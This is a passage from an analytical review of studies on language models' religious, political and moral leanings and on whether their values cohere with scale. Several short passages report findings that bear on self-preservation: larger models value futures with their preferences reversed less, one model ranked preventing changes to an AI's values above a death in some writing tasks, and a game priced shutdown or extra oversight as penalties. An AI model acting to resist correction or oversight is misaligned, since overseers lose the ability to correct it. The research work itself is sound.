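This is weak evidence of any settled religious identity. Such tests can include questions about how often the respondent attends religious services, which a model can answer only as an imagined person. The results of the two questionnaires agreed only moderately. Vicuna, an early open chat model, fell into a non-religious group on the Pew test but was neutral about nearly everything on the other one. As with the Political Compass, a neutral score may mean that a model's answers don't depend on the statements. Multiple-choice answers also differ from conversation, where an assistant can reply that it is a program and has no religion.

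### The ten questions behind the cultural map

The World Values Survey's cultural map allows a better comparison between models and people, because respondents in about a hundred countries have answered the same ten questions. Johnson lists the questions with their loadings on the map's two axes.

| Axis | Question | Loading | Secular-rational or self-expressive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional to secular-rational | How important is God in your life? | 0.70 | Not important |
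| | Which qualities should children learn? | 0.61 | Independence and determination, not obedience and religious faith |
| | Is abortion ever justifiable? | 0.61 | Yes |
| | How proud are you of your nationality? | 0.60 | Not proud |
| | Would greater respect for authority be good? | 0.51 | No |
| Survival to self-expression | How happy are you? | 0.59 | Happy |
| | Which matters more, security or self-expression and quality of life? | 0.59 | Self-expression and quality of life |
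| | Is homosexuality ever justifiable? | 0.58 | Yes |
| | Have you signed a petition? | 0.54 | Yes |
| | Can most people be trusted? | 0.44 | Yes |

Only two of the five questions on the traditional axis mention religion, and one of them combines religious faith with obedience. A model can therefore score as secular-rational mainly because of its answers about abortion, authority and patriotism.

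Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, turn a model's answers into a position on the map. For each question, they take the model's average answer, subtract the average of all the people surveyed, and divide by the standard deviation of people's answers, so that questions with different scales are comparable. They reverse some signs so that a higher number always means more secular or more self-expressive. The position on each axis is the average of its values. The traditional axis has eight values, including four from the question about children, one each for independence, determination, religious faith and obedience.

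Some of the questions assume that the respondent is human, which can distort the result. Suppose that on a four-point scale of national pride, where 4 means "not at all proud", people average 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8. A model might average 2.8 simply because it has no nationality. Its value for this question would be (2.8 − 1.6) / 0.8, or 1.5. Dividing this by eight gives a shift of about 0.19 units towards the secular end. The average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so a question that isn't about religion would move the model nearly half that distance.

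The wording of the answer options also affects the results. Johnson found that Google's PaLM tended to choose positive answers such as "very important" whatever the question. Correcting for this roughly halved the probability of PaLM answering that religion was "very important" in its life. But the correction replaces the model's general tendency to choose each option with the rate at which people choose it, which also pulls the result towards human answers.

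### Where current models fall on the map

EurekAlert!'s *ChatGPT cultural values map* shows where Tao and colleagues, in an earlier study, placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, among 107 countries and territories. Daryani and colleagues cite this study as one of several early ones in which models' answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

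In June 2026 The Economist gave the World Values Survey to 25 recent models. According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), the models were often more secular than the average respondent in every country surveyed. All but one fell in the self-expression half of the survey's cultural map, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash went beyond even Sweden. The exception was Talkie, a model trained only on text published before 1931, which was more conservative and less secular than the others. Even Talkie was less traditional than Latin American and African countries, whose values none of the 25 models reflected.

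Grok 4.2 was the most conservative of the recent models and distinctly more traditional than the rest. The Economist also found large differences between models from the same developer. Two DeepSeek models, R1 and V4 Flash, are at opposite ends of the models' range on the traditional axis, while R1 is almost level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Il Post adds that a third, DeepSeek V3.2, was unusually conservative on abortion, gay marriage and gun control, whereas other Chinese models were mostly progressive. Those models' progressive answers fit the finding of *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) that American values persist in Chinese models. A developer's nationality and the position of its previous model are therefore poor guides to how secular its models are.

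Models can describe religious populations quite well when asked to. Their own secular answers are therefore better explained by the point of view they adopt when the prompt doesn't specify one than by a lack of knowledge about religious societies. Daryani and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer the ten questions. On average, the estimates were between 0.15 and 0.24 units from each country's real position, and they were most accurate for Iran. Claude, GPT and Gemini placed countries about 0.05 units too far towards the traditional end, and Qwen placed them slightly too far towards the secular end. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", without a country, the average distance rose to between 0.49 and 0.62.

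### Religion in everyday advice

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models bring up religion when a question doesn't mention it but a religious perspective might help. Its AllFaith benchmark has 150 questions, such as "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" and "What happens after we die?" Of these, 109 come from real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers and their partners, based mainly at American universities with religious affiliations, contributed the rest, including 26 from Latter-day Saint materials.

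Each of 27 models answered every question once, with no standing instructions from a developer. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored each answer 1 if it referred to a religious idea, practice or leader, even in passing in a list, and 0 if it did not. The average was 0.084, so religion appeared in about one answer in twelve. Most models scored close to 0.1, but Grok 4.20 mentioned religion much more often. The researchers suggest that Grok may have picked this up from posts on the social network X, where people often argue about religion, but they did not test this.

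The judge may have missed some mentions of religion. In one published example, a user regrets the mistakes of the past year, and GPT-5.4 suggests talking to a therapist, counsellor, "spiritual advisor" or trusted mentor. The researchers present this as an answer with no religious content.

A more serious limitation is that 0.084 does not estimate how often models mention religion in general. The researchers used language models to search 838,000 conversations for questions whose answers would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality. After adding the contributed questions, they had 343. They kept the 150 with the largest mismatch between what models did and what people expected, which made the gap larger than it would have been for a random sample of the 343.

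The expectations come from a survey of 1,125 American adults. Each rated whether they would expect the answers to ten questions to refer to religion, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The average was about 3, or "maybe". Religious respondents gave higher ratings, but non-religious ones also gave moderate ratings. Across all 343 questions, the correlation between people's expectations and the models' mentions was only 0.26, so expectations account for about 7 per cent of the variation in how often models mention religion. This figure is more informative than the headline score because it includes the questions the researchers later dropped. It suggests that models mention religion rarely and on different questions from the ones where people expect it.

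Wingate and colleagues also conclude that models treat religion as relevant to abstract questions, such as those about death or truth, but neglect it in practical matters such as grief and marriage. However, one passage in their paper reports relatively high scores for questions about grief and happiness, while another lists both topics among the lowest, so the pattern needs a clearer test before anyone relies on it.

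### Is leaving religion out neutral?

One objection is that an assistant should not bring up religion unless the user does. Someone who asks how to cope with a death may be an atheist or belong to a different faith from the one the assistant mentions. Suggesting prayer to millions of strangers could look like preaching. Wingate and colleagues accept that developers may reasonably worry about this.

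The researchers reply that leaving religion out also has an effect, because an assistant that gives advice has to recommend something. In their informal tests, models often suggested talking to a friend, teacher or coach but rarely to a priest or an imam, and recommended meditation but not prayer. At least three quarters of the world's population identifies with a religion, so a list of only secular sources of help leaves out one that many people would turn to. The survey suggests that people without a religion can see its relevance too. The researchers suggest mentioning religion as one possible source of support, or asking whether the user would like a religious perspective, but they do not want it in every answer.

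The survey supports this reply only in part. It covered questions that "may come up in conversation between two ordinary people", and people may expect something different from a computer program. People may also expect a reference to religion without wanting one. For example, a person might expect a neighbour to mention God and be glad when an assistant doesn't. An average of "maybe" is also consistent with mentioning religion in some answers and leaving it out of others.

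The case for mentioning religion also varies with the question. Asked "How old is the universe?", one of the benchmark's examples, GPT-5.4 answered that it is about 13.8 billion years old and explained how scientists know. The researchers count the absence of creation stories as an omission, but the user asked only for a fact. The case is stronger for the user who regrets past mistakes. GPT-5.4 offered that person a seven-step plan that left out religion, although many religions have long-established practices of confession and forgiveness for this situation. Where an answer already lists several kinds of help, including a religious one adds little length and doesn't commit the assistant to any belief.

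Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in the documents OpenAI and Anthropic publish about how their models should behave. They infer that the models' silence on religion is probably an unplanned result of training. If so, it is hard to defend as a deliberate policy of neutrality, though it may still be a reasonable default.

### Advice on changing religion

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) found that most models leaned against unbelief, even though assistants may bring up religion less often than people expect. The study used 12 religious groups, atheism and agnosticism as its 14 categories. In each prompt, a user who has belonged to one category their whole life feels drawn to another and asks for the model's thoughts. Twenty models responded to all 182 possible moves between categories, and GPT-5.4 scored each of the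 3,640 responses from 1 (strongly discourages the move) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Its scores agreed closely with those of six human raters on a sample of 28 responses.

The main measure is the average score for joining a religion minus the average score for leaving it. If a model averages 4.8 when users want to become Catholic and 4.0 when Catholics want to leave, its preference for Catholicism is 0.8. If it averages 4.5 for joining atheism and 5.2 for leaving it, its preference for atheism is −0.7.

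Each response counts twice in this calculation, once towards leaving one category and once towards joining another. A model's 14 preferences must therefore add up to zero, so it cannot favour one religion without disfavouring something else. A negative score for atheism means that the model encourages moves out of atheism more than moves into it, not that it is hostile to atheists. Of the 13 possible moves in each direction, 12 are to or from a religion.

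All 20 models favoured Catholicism and disfavoured the Jehovah's Witnesses. On average they also favoured the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism and disfavoured atheism and agnosticism. The odds that a model encouraged someone to leave atheism were about twice the odds for Catholicism. DeepSeek Chat v3.1, for example, described a move from atheism to Sikhism as a step towards meaning, community and ethical living, and the judge gave this answer the top score of 7. When a Catholic felt drawn to agnosticism, Llama 4 Maverick suggested prayer, scripture and a talk with a spiritual leader, and its answer scored 2.

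The models' answers differed on most of the other categories. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured Buddhism, while Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4 and two other models strongly disfavoured it, so Buddhism's average was close to neutral. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversion in general, whatever the religions involved, while the rest tended to encourage it. Israelsen and colleagues consider either approach defensible if a model applies it consistently.

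Models can treat religions differently without being biased. When a user was thinking of joining the Jehovah's Witnesses, models warned that the group shuns members who leave, which is relevant to the decision. A model that gave the same advice about every religion would have to ignore such differences. It is harder to find a similar reason for preferring Catholicism to atheism. Models may do so partly because they tend to support what a user wants, and because it is easier to write warmly about gaining a community than about leaving one. But that would not explain why Grok 4.20, unlike most other models, favoured joining atheism and agnosticism.

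Grok is the clearest example of why these measures need to be kept separate, since a model that often mentions religion does not necessarily favour it. Grok 4.20 mentioned religion more than any other model in everyday advice, and The Economist's Grok 4.2, probably the same model, was on the traditional side of the cultural map. In the conversion study, however, Grok 4.20 encouraged people to become atheists more than it encouraged them to stop being atheists. It also treated religions more unequally than any other model did, with strongly worded responses in more than 20 per cent of cases for every category.

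### Models that claim to be conscious

A model's answers about God can change when researchers alter something that seems to have little to do with religion. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) studied three small chat models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. By default, these models mostly deny having a mind.

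While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers found the difference between a model's activations when it agrees that it is conscious and when it denies it. Adding this difference, called the "consciousness vector", to the activations while the model answers makes the model claim to be conscious, without further training. The degree of mind the models attributed to themselves rose from 2.17 to 7.04 on a scale from 0 to 10.

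The researchers then asked other questions, including some about religion from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. The table gives averages for the three models.

| Question | Default | With the vector | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in God (1 to 6) | 4.58 | 5.01 | – |
| Supernatural beliefs, 13 items (0 to 3) | 1.20 | 2.11 | – |
| Belief in God (−1 to 1) | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
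| Life after death (−1 to 1) | −0.73 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Do animals have minds? (0 to 10) | 4.04 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Do natural objects have minds? (0 to 10) | 2.26 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Does technology have a mind? (0 to 10) | 1.88 | 6.82 | 1.86 |

(The two default figures for belief in God do not match, since 4.58 is well above the middle of its scale and 0.03 is almost exactly neutral. The researchers presumably scored the answers in two ways.)

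The models' religious answers changed most on life after death, going from a fairly firm no to a yes almost as strong as people's. Across 95 survey questions about religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom, the models' answers became more like people's in all five areas.

Kim and colleagues conclude that training assistants not to claim consciousness also suppresses religious and spiritual answers as a side effect. People who tend to see minds in non-human things are also more likely to believe in the supernatural, and models may have learned this association from human writing. In support of their conclusion, the researchers found that reducing the influence of the models' safety training also moved the answers towards belief, by about half as much.

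The last two rows of the table suggest another possibility, that the vector makes the models more likely to agree with claims about minds, spirits and gods in general. With the vector added, the models' score for human beings stayed at about 7, and their scores for technology and natural objects were nearly the same. People give technology less than 2, so the vector made the models much less like people on these questions. A test with reversed statements, such as "there is no life after death", would help to distinguish this general effect from a more specific change in religious answers.

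The models' scores on tests of reasoning, including reasoning about other people's thoughts, hardly changed, so the same model, with the same parameters and about the same measured ability, can give either a doubtful or a believing answer about God. On either interpretation, this weakens the idea that a model's default secular answers follow directly from its knowledge and reasoning ability. However, the evidence comes from three models with at most 9B parameters, and larger models might be harder to shift.

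### Secular answers and model size

None of these studies tests whether models become more secular as they grow. The mostly 7B models that Liu and colleagues tested looked religious, and the newer, generally larger models on The Economist's map look secular, but this difference may not be due to size. The two sets of models answered different questionnaires and came out about two years apart, and small models often answer questionnaires erratically.

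Other details don't fit a simple trend. The two models that went beyond Sweden on The Economist's map, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash, are both smaller models in their families. Israelsen and colleagues say that conversion advice varied with model size, but they break down their results by model and religion. Johnson placed two sizes of PaLM, 62B and 540B, on the cultural map, but two models from 2022 cannot establish a trend.

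A proper test would put the same religious questions to every model in a series of increasing size, and to the matching base models, with the answer options in different orders. It would also have to account for random answers, which make a model look moderate on the Political Compass but can make it look secular on the cultural map, where zero represents the average person. If people average 8 on a ten-point scale for the importance of God, a model that picks numbers at random averages 5.5 and looks secular. A larger model could therefore appear more religious than a small one only because its answers are less random.

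## Whether larger models hold more coherent values

A model's values are coherent to the degree that its choices fit one ranking of outcomes. A model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If it picks C over A, its preferences form a cycle, and no ranking can account for all three choices. The best-known study found far fewer cycles in more capable models, and a later study with different questions partly confirmed this. A stricter test found no steady rise in coherence with size.

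Three outcomes form three pairs, and a model's choices within those pairs can combine in eight ways, two of which are cycles. A model that answers at random therefore produces a cycle a quarter of the time, and this rate should fall once models respond to the content of the options.

### From choices to utilities

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty or a national carbon tax in the United States. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and told it to answer with the letter of the one it preferred. They asked each question ten times in each order. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to test in full, so the researchers started with random pairs and then added pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value and had had few comparisons so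 far.

The next step is to fit a Thurstonian model, a statistical model of choice that gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much the chooser values it. The utility varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chooser picks x over y whenever x's utility comes out higher, which happens with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

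where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Suppose the fall in poverty has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and the kayak a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference in means is 0.8, and the square root of 0.36 + 0.64 is 1, so the model should choose the fall in poverty with probability Φ(0.8), or 79 per cent. If a government shutdown has a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the same formula gives a 95 per cent chance that the model will choose the fall in poverty over the shutdown, even if nobody has asked it to compare the two.

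Mazeika and colleagues measure coherence by fitting the utilities to some of the pairs and counting how often they predict the favoured outcome in the others. The predictions would be poor for a model with many cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, because no three mean utilities can be ordered that way.

### Results across 23 models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open and 5 proprietary chat models. They describe their results as effects of scale, but mostly plot them against scores on MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro. The results are therefore about capability at least as much as parameter count.

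As scores rose, the probability of a cycle fell sharply, to below 1 per cent in the largest models. The models' preferences also became more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better. More capable models came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activations, more accurately in larger models. This shows that the network contains the information, but not that the model uses it when it acts.

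The main complication is that some models pick the same letter regardless of the order of the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format has no option for it. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000. It consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000, so it was clearly responding to the content. Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into a 50-50 preference, which the researchers found greatly improved the fit.

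That interpretation is convincing for GPT-4o, but a small model that always answers "A" because it can't handle the question would also end up with 50-50 preferences. Its sampled choices would form cycles at the chance rate of 25 per cent. This position bias becomes rarer in larger models, which could explain part of the fall in cycles. Random answers can similarly hide a small model's political lean.

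A separate study allows a rough check. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose which of two Quora questions to answer, and then answer it. Cycles became less common as scores on a broad capability index rose, with a correlation of −0.67. Without the six models that strongly favoured one position, the correlation was still −0.60. But on a set of professional work assignments, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures, arguing that cycles caused by position bias are still incoherent. That is reasonable for describing behaviour, but less helpful for deciding whether larger models have more consistent values or are simply better at taking the test.

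### Whether models' values converge

Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar utilities, regardless of developer. They compared each pair of models by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of utilities are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. They suspect overlapping training text causes the similarity.

Models' measured values would converge somewhat even if their underlying values stayed the same. Suppose all models share one ranking and differ only in how noisily they express it. If two weak models' measured utilities each correlate at 0.6 with that ranking, and their errors are independent, the two sets of utilities correlate with each other at 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). For two strong models at 0.95 each, the correlation is about 0.90.

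Noise is probably only part of the explanation. In this example, a weak and a strong model would have a correlation of 0.57, so weak models should agree more with strong ones than with one another. For the work assignments, Wang and colleagues found instead that models tended to agree with others of similar strength, so some preferences seem to differ between weak and strong models. Agreement also depends on the subject. The typical correlation between two models was about 0.79 for types of question and between 0.5 and 0.6 for industries. The similarity in moral profiles among recent assistants may likewise hold only for the subjects researchers have tested.

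Mazeika and colleagues wrote 150 US policy proposals, including one to abolish the federal death penalty, and computed each model's utilities for them. For comparison, they had Llama 3.3 70B answer as more than 30 politicians and party averages. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which profiles differ most. The main direction separated left from right, and most of the language models were close together. The researchers consider this consistent with earlier reports of a left-wing lean.

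The map is better evidence of the models' similarity to each other than of how far left they are. One model simulated the politicians on it, and may have exaggerated their differences or made allies too similar. For instance, its simulations of Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98. The map also doesn't show whether the leftward lean grows with capability.

### Retraining a model towards simulated citizens

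A model's leanings might be difficult to correct if coherent values were hard to change. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models assigned lower utility to futures in which their preferences had been reversed. They stress that this does not show that models resist such changes, and they changed one small model's preferences with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

The target was a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to represent the public. The researchers simulated one with Llama 3.3 70B. They took profiles from American census data, including age, occupation, income and state, and randomly made each simulated citizen a Democrat or a Republican. Six citizens voted on each pair of outcomes, and the share choosing the first outcome became the target probability, so four votes out of six gave 67 per cent. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B to match these probabilities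 on 10,196 questions. A second term in the training objective kept the model's internal activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

The model's agreement with the majority of the simulated citizens rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent on 2,550 questions left out of the training. Its lean on the political map became visibly smaller. When asked open-ended questions, it named its highest-utility option 30.0 per cent of the time, down from 36.6 per cent.

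The experiment shows that about 10,000 examples can move an 8B model's preferences towards a chosen target, including on questions not in those examples. The target may not represent Americans, however. The instructions told simulated Democrats not to assume far-left views but told simulated Republicans not to assume moderate ones, which probably moved the target to the right. There were no independents, and a language model supplied every vote. The researchers did not repeat the experiment on a larger model, so it cannot show whether more coherent values are harder to change.

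### Strengthening one feature at a time

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that consistency on a fixed list of outcomes is too easy a test. If a model prefers A to B because of some good feature of A, it should still prefer A to B when A has more of that feature. They took outcomes from the list used by Mazeika and colleagues and turned each into a "ladder" of seven tiers. The original is the fourth tier, with three worse versions below it and three better ones above. The example in the instructions for writing the tiers is a generator whose quality ranges from poor to excellent.

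Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the tiers, and people marked 35 ladders for revision. GPT-5.5 then checked whether the order of the tiers was clear and whether each step changed only the intended feature. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed. The researchers compared every tier with each of 30 fixed statements 20 times, 10 times in each order. This gives 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often each of a ladder's seven tiers beat one statement.

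A curve is monotone if it never falls from one tier to the next. Ajayi and colleagues give the example of a model that chooses the seven tiers with frequencies of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90, which is a monotone curve. If the fifth figure were 0.48 instead of 0.65, the curve would not be monotone, because the model would choose the fifth tier less often than the fourth even though the fifth is better. For most of the models, the table shows the percentage of curves that were monotone.

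| Model | Without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 | – |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2 | – |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, the middle model scored highest both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning, although it is far less capable. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not simply rise with size. They suggest that training a smaller model to imitate a larger one (distillation) may make it more coherent, but they did not test this.

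The table shows that a larger, more capable model can be less coherent than a smaller one from the same family, but these results do not rule out a trend over a wider range of sizes. The smallest model here has 3B parameters, while Mazeika and colleagues used models as small as 0.5B, which are much more likely to give erratic answers. OpenAI has also not published the sizes of the GPT-5.4 models.

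Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points, and Nano with reasoning scored higher than the Standard model without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size, but the evidence supports a large benefit only for GPT-5.4. Reasoning had a small effect on Opus and Nemotron, and it lowered GLM-4.5's score by almost 9 points.

The category results are a weaker basis for claims about religion. Religion was among the least coherent categories. Averaged over the models, 40 per cent of its curves passed without reasoning and 43 per cent with it, compared with 68 and 89 per cent of curves about life and species. The researchers suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. But only one of the 100 ladders concerns religion, so a single awkwardly worded tier could explain the result. The method also excludes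 the most contested questions, such as growth in the number of Muslims, Hindus or Jews, because every ladder needs an agreed direction.

### How a good fit can coexist with failed ladders

Across 16 configurations, an average of 59.5 per cent of curves passed, so curves failed far more often than cycles appeared (fewer than 1 per cent of cases). This is partly because a curve has six steps and fails if any one of them is wrong. If the steps were independent, a pass rate of 59.5 per cent would mean that about one step in twelve goes the wrong way. For GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, it would be one step in five.

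Predicting choices from the fitted utilities is also easier, because many of the 500 outcomes are far apart in value, such as a kayak and an asteroid impact, and a prediction only has to identify the favoured outcome to count as correct. Neighbouring tiers differ much less, so a model can have a clear overall ranking and still make mistakes between close alternatives. The ladder data match this pattern, since the best-fitting monotone curve accounted for an average of 93 per cent of the variation in each curve.

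A curve can also fail without the model's preferences forming a cycle. Suppose the model chooses the fourth tier over a statement 90 per cent of the time, but the fifth tier only 80 per cent of the time. The curve fails, but the model still prefers both tiers to the statement. In a cycle, the model would prefer the fourth tier to the statement, the statement to the fifth tier, and the fifth tier to the fourth. Ajayi and colleagues describe failures as intransitive preferences, but this is true only when the curve crosses 50 per cent.

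A language model whose choices fit the Thurstonian model perfectly can still fail a ladder. Suppose the fourth tier has a mean utility of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the fifth has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Against a statement with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the language model picks the fourth tier with probability Φ(1.0 / 0.5), or 98 per cent, and the fifth with probability Φ(1.2 / 1.26), or 83 per cent. It picks the better outcome less often because its evaluation of that outcome varies more.

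The test can also overstate coherence, because a flat curve counts as monotone. A model that always answers "A" would choose every tier half the time and pass on every curve. Opus 4.6 has the highest score in the table, but its curves were nearly flat on average, and only 58 per cent of them showed a statistically significant rise when it reasoned. Some of its apparent coherence may therefore be indifference to the tiers, although it could tell them apart and ordered them correctly about 98 per cent of the time when they were compared directly.

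The base model of GLM-4.5 passed 10.1 per cent of its curves, compared with 79.5 per cent for the chat version without reasoning. This gap may not mean that post-training creates coherence, because the researchers scored the base model from its token probabilities instead of counting its answers. Exact probabilities are almost never tied, so a tiny dip could make a curve fail when it would have passed with counted answers.

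A model that always picked the longer description would never produce a cycle, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly, but this wouldn't show that it had values. To guard against such superficial rules, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages and changed the labels, punctuation and phrasing. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. The ladders also test whether choices follow the feature that is supposed to matter. Passing both the coherence and ladder tests would be good evidence that a model has a stable tendency to favour certain outcomes, but not that it has beliefs or desires.

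*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) also varied the strength of a consequence. Eight models played a game in which they could pick 1, 2 or 3 for that many points. In most versions, picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or closer human oversight, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another, picking 2 earned free time. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence met the paper's standard for a coherent trade-off, and 26 showed no trade-off at all. However, a model that always picks 3 is still consistent. It may give shutdown no weight, especially as the prompt sets maximising points as the goal.

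### Neutral answers and changes of setting

The forced choices in these tests also hide indifference. Mazeika and colleagues used the utilities to calculate exchange rates between groups of people, and reported that GPT-4o would trade about 10 Christian lives for one atheist life, and about 10 American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o on two rating scales. The model again favoured some countries when the scale had no neutral option, but it chose "No preference" for every pair when that option was available.

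Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They note that a model may deny valuing one nationality above another when asked outright, even though its choices as a whole imply that it does. A neutral answer could result from training to give the acceptable response. Khan and colleagues reply that the ranking may be a product of the format and should not count as a deep bias. Their experiment shows that the format matters, but it can't settle which answer better describes the model. They averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, and tested only one model.

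Another reason for caution is that a large exchange rate can come from a slight preference between groups when the number of lives has little effect on the model's utilities. Mazeika and colleagues describe the utility of saving N lives in a group as a × ln N + b, where a measures how much the number of lives matters and b how much the model favours the group. If two groups have the same a and their values of b differ by 0.23, the exchange rate between them is e^(0.23 / a). This is about 1.26 lives for one when a is 1, and about 10 for one when a is 0.1.

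Exchange rates also change with the task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the utility measurements for 50 outcomes with five models. The models made the same choices in answer to a plain question and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. But on average 61 per cent of a model's outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and for the typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across settings was about 2.5 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions in a school essay, in two regions in a video script and in none in the other settings.

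Of the five models, Trhlik and colleagues describe Claude, the most capable, as the most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B as the least. This seems to contradict the idea that values become more settled as models improve. By one measure, though, the two models were almost equal, with an outcome's rank moving by an average of 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama. Claude's changes were more often statistically significant, but that may only mean its answers contained less noise. However, Claude's exchange rates varied more, by a factor of 3.7 compared with 1.7 for Llama. A capable model may be more consistent within one setting but adjust more when the setting changes, just as larger models follow political personas more closely.

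### Whether the rankings guide behaviour

If utilities describe a model's values in the ordinary sense, they should affect more than its answers to questions about preference. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and found that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. This links the utilities to answers in a different format, but the models were still only stating a choice.

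Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's preferences affect the quality of its work. They first fitted utilities for seven recent models in four areas: religions, nationalities, animal species and political policies. The fits predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. The fit for Qwen3.5 9B predicted 93.6 per cent, about as many as the fits for the much larger models, so by this measure the advantage of size may have largely disappeared among recent models.

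The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They were told that if the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which was one they had ranked either high or low. Judges who could not see this offer preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome in 51.2 per cent of decided cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. The corresponding figure for a direct appeal to make an effort was 76.8 per cent, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it.

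Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking does not by itself show that a model is motivated to bring about what it ranks highly. The models might have ignored the promises because the competition was obviously imaginary, but they did respond to at least some imaginary consequences. When the sponsor's cause was plainly harmful, their work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work done for no stated cause.

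## What the pretraining text contributes

Pretraining is the first stage of training. In the few pretraining collections that outsiders can inspect, left-leaning political writing is more common than right-leaning writing. Experiments also show that training models on different text produces different leanings. It is less clear how much of the typical chat model's lean comes from pretraining text, and there is very little direct evidence that the text explains any trend with model size.

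### How predicting text can leave a lean

During pretraining, a model learns which continuations are common in which contexts. If a passage begins "As a lifelong trade unionist, I think the top rate of tax should", the word "rise" is more probable than "fall". A survey question on its own gives few clues about who is answering, so the model's probabilities reflect a mixture of the answers that different people might have written.

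The first-stage training text of Olmo 3 contains about 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, so 64 per cent of its political documents lean left. A model that reproduces this mixture will lean left, but only because more of the writers do. For example, if 90 per cent of the left-leaning writers and 20 per cent of the right-leaning ones support some policy, the model will support it with a probability of 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.2, or 65 per cent.

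The mixture of views that shapes an answer is rarely that of the whole training collection, because the wording of the question also gives some context. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes an extreme case, Polish models trained only on text written before 1918. A model with 349 million parameters wrote a newspaper column with invented figures about foreign Jews when given a phrase of the period about "the Jewish question in Galicia". The same model wrote a birth notice when given "We are informed from Warsaw that". These are single samples, but they illustrate how a view in the training text may appear only when the prompt raises the subject.

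### The political content of open collections

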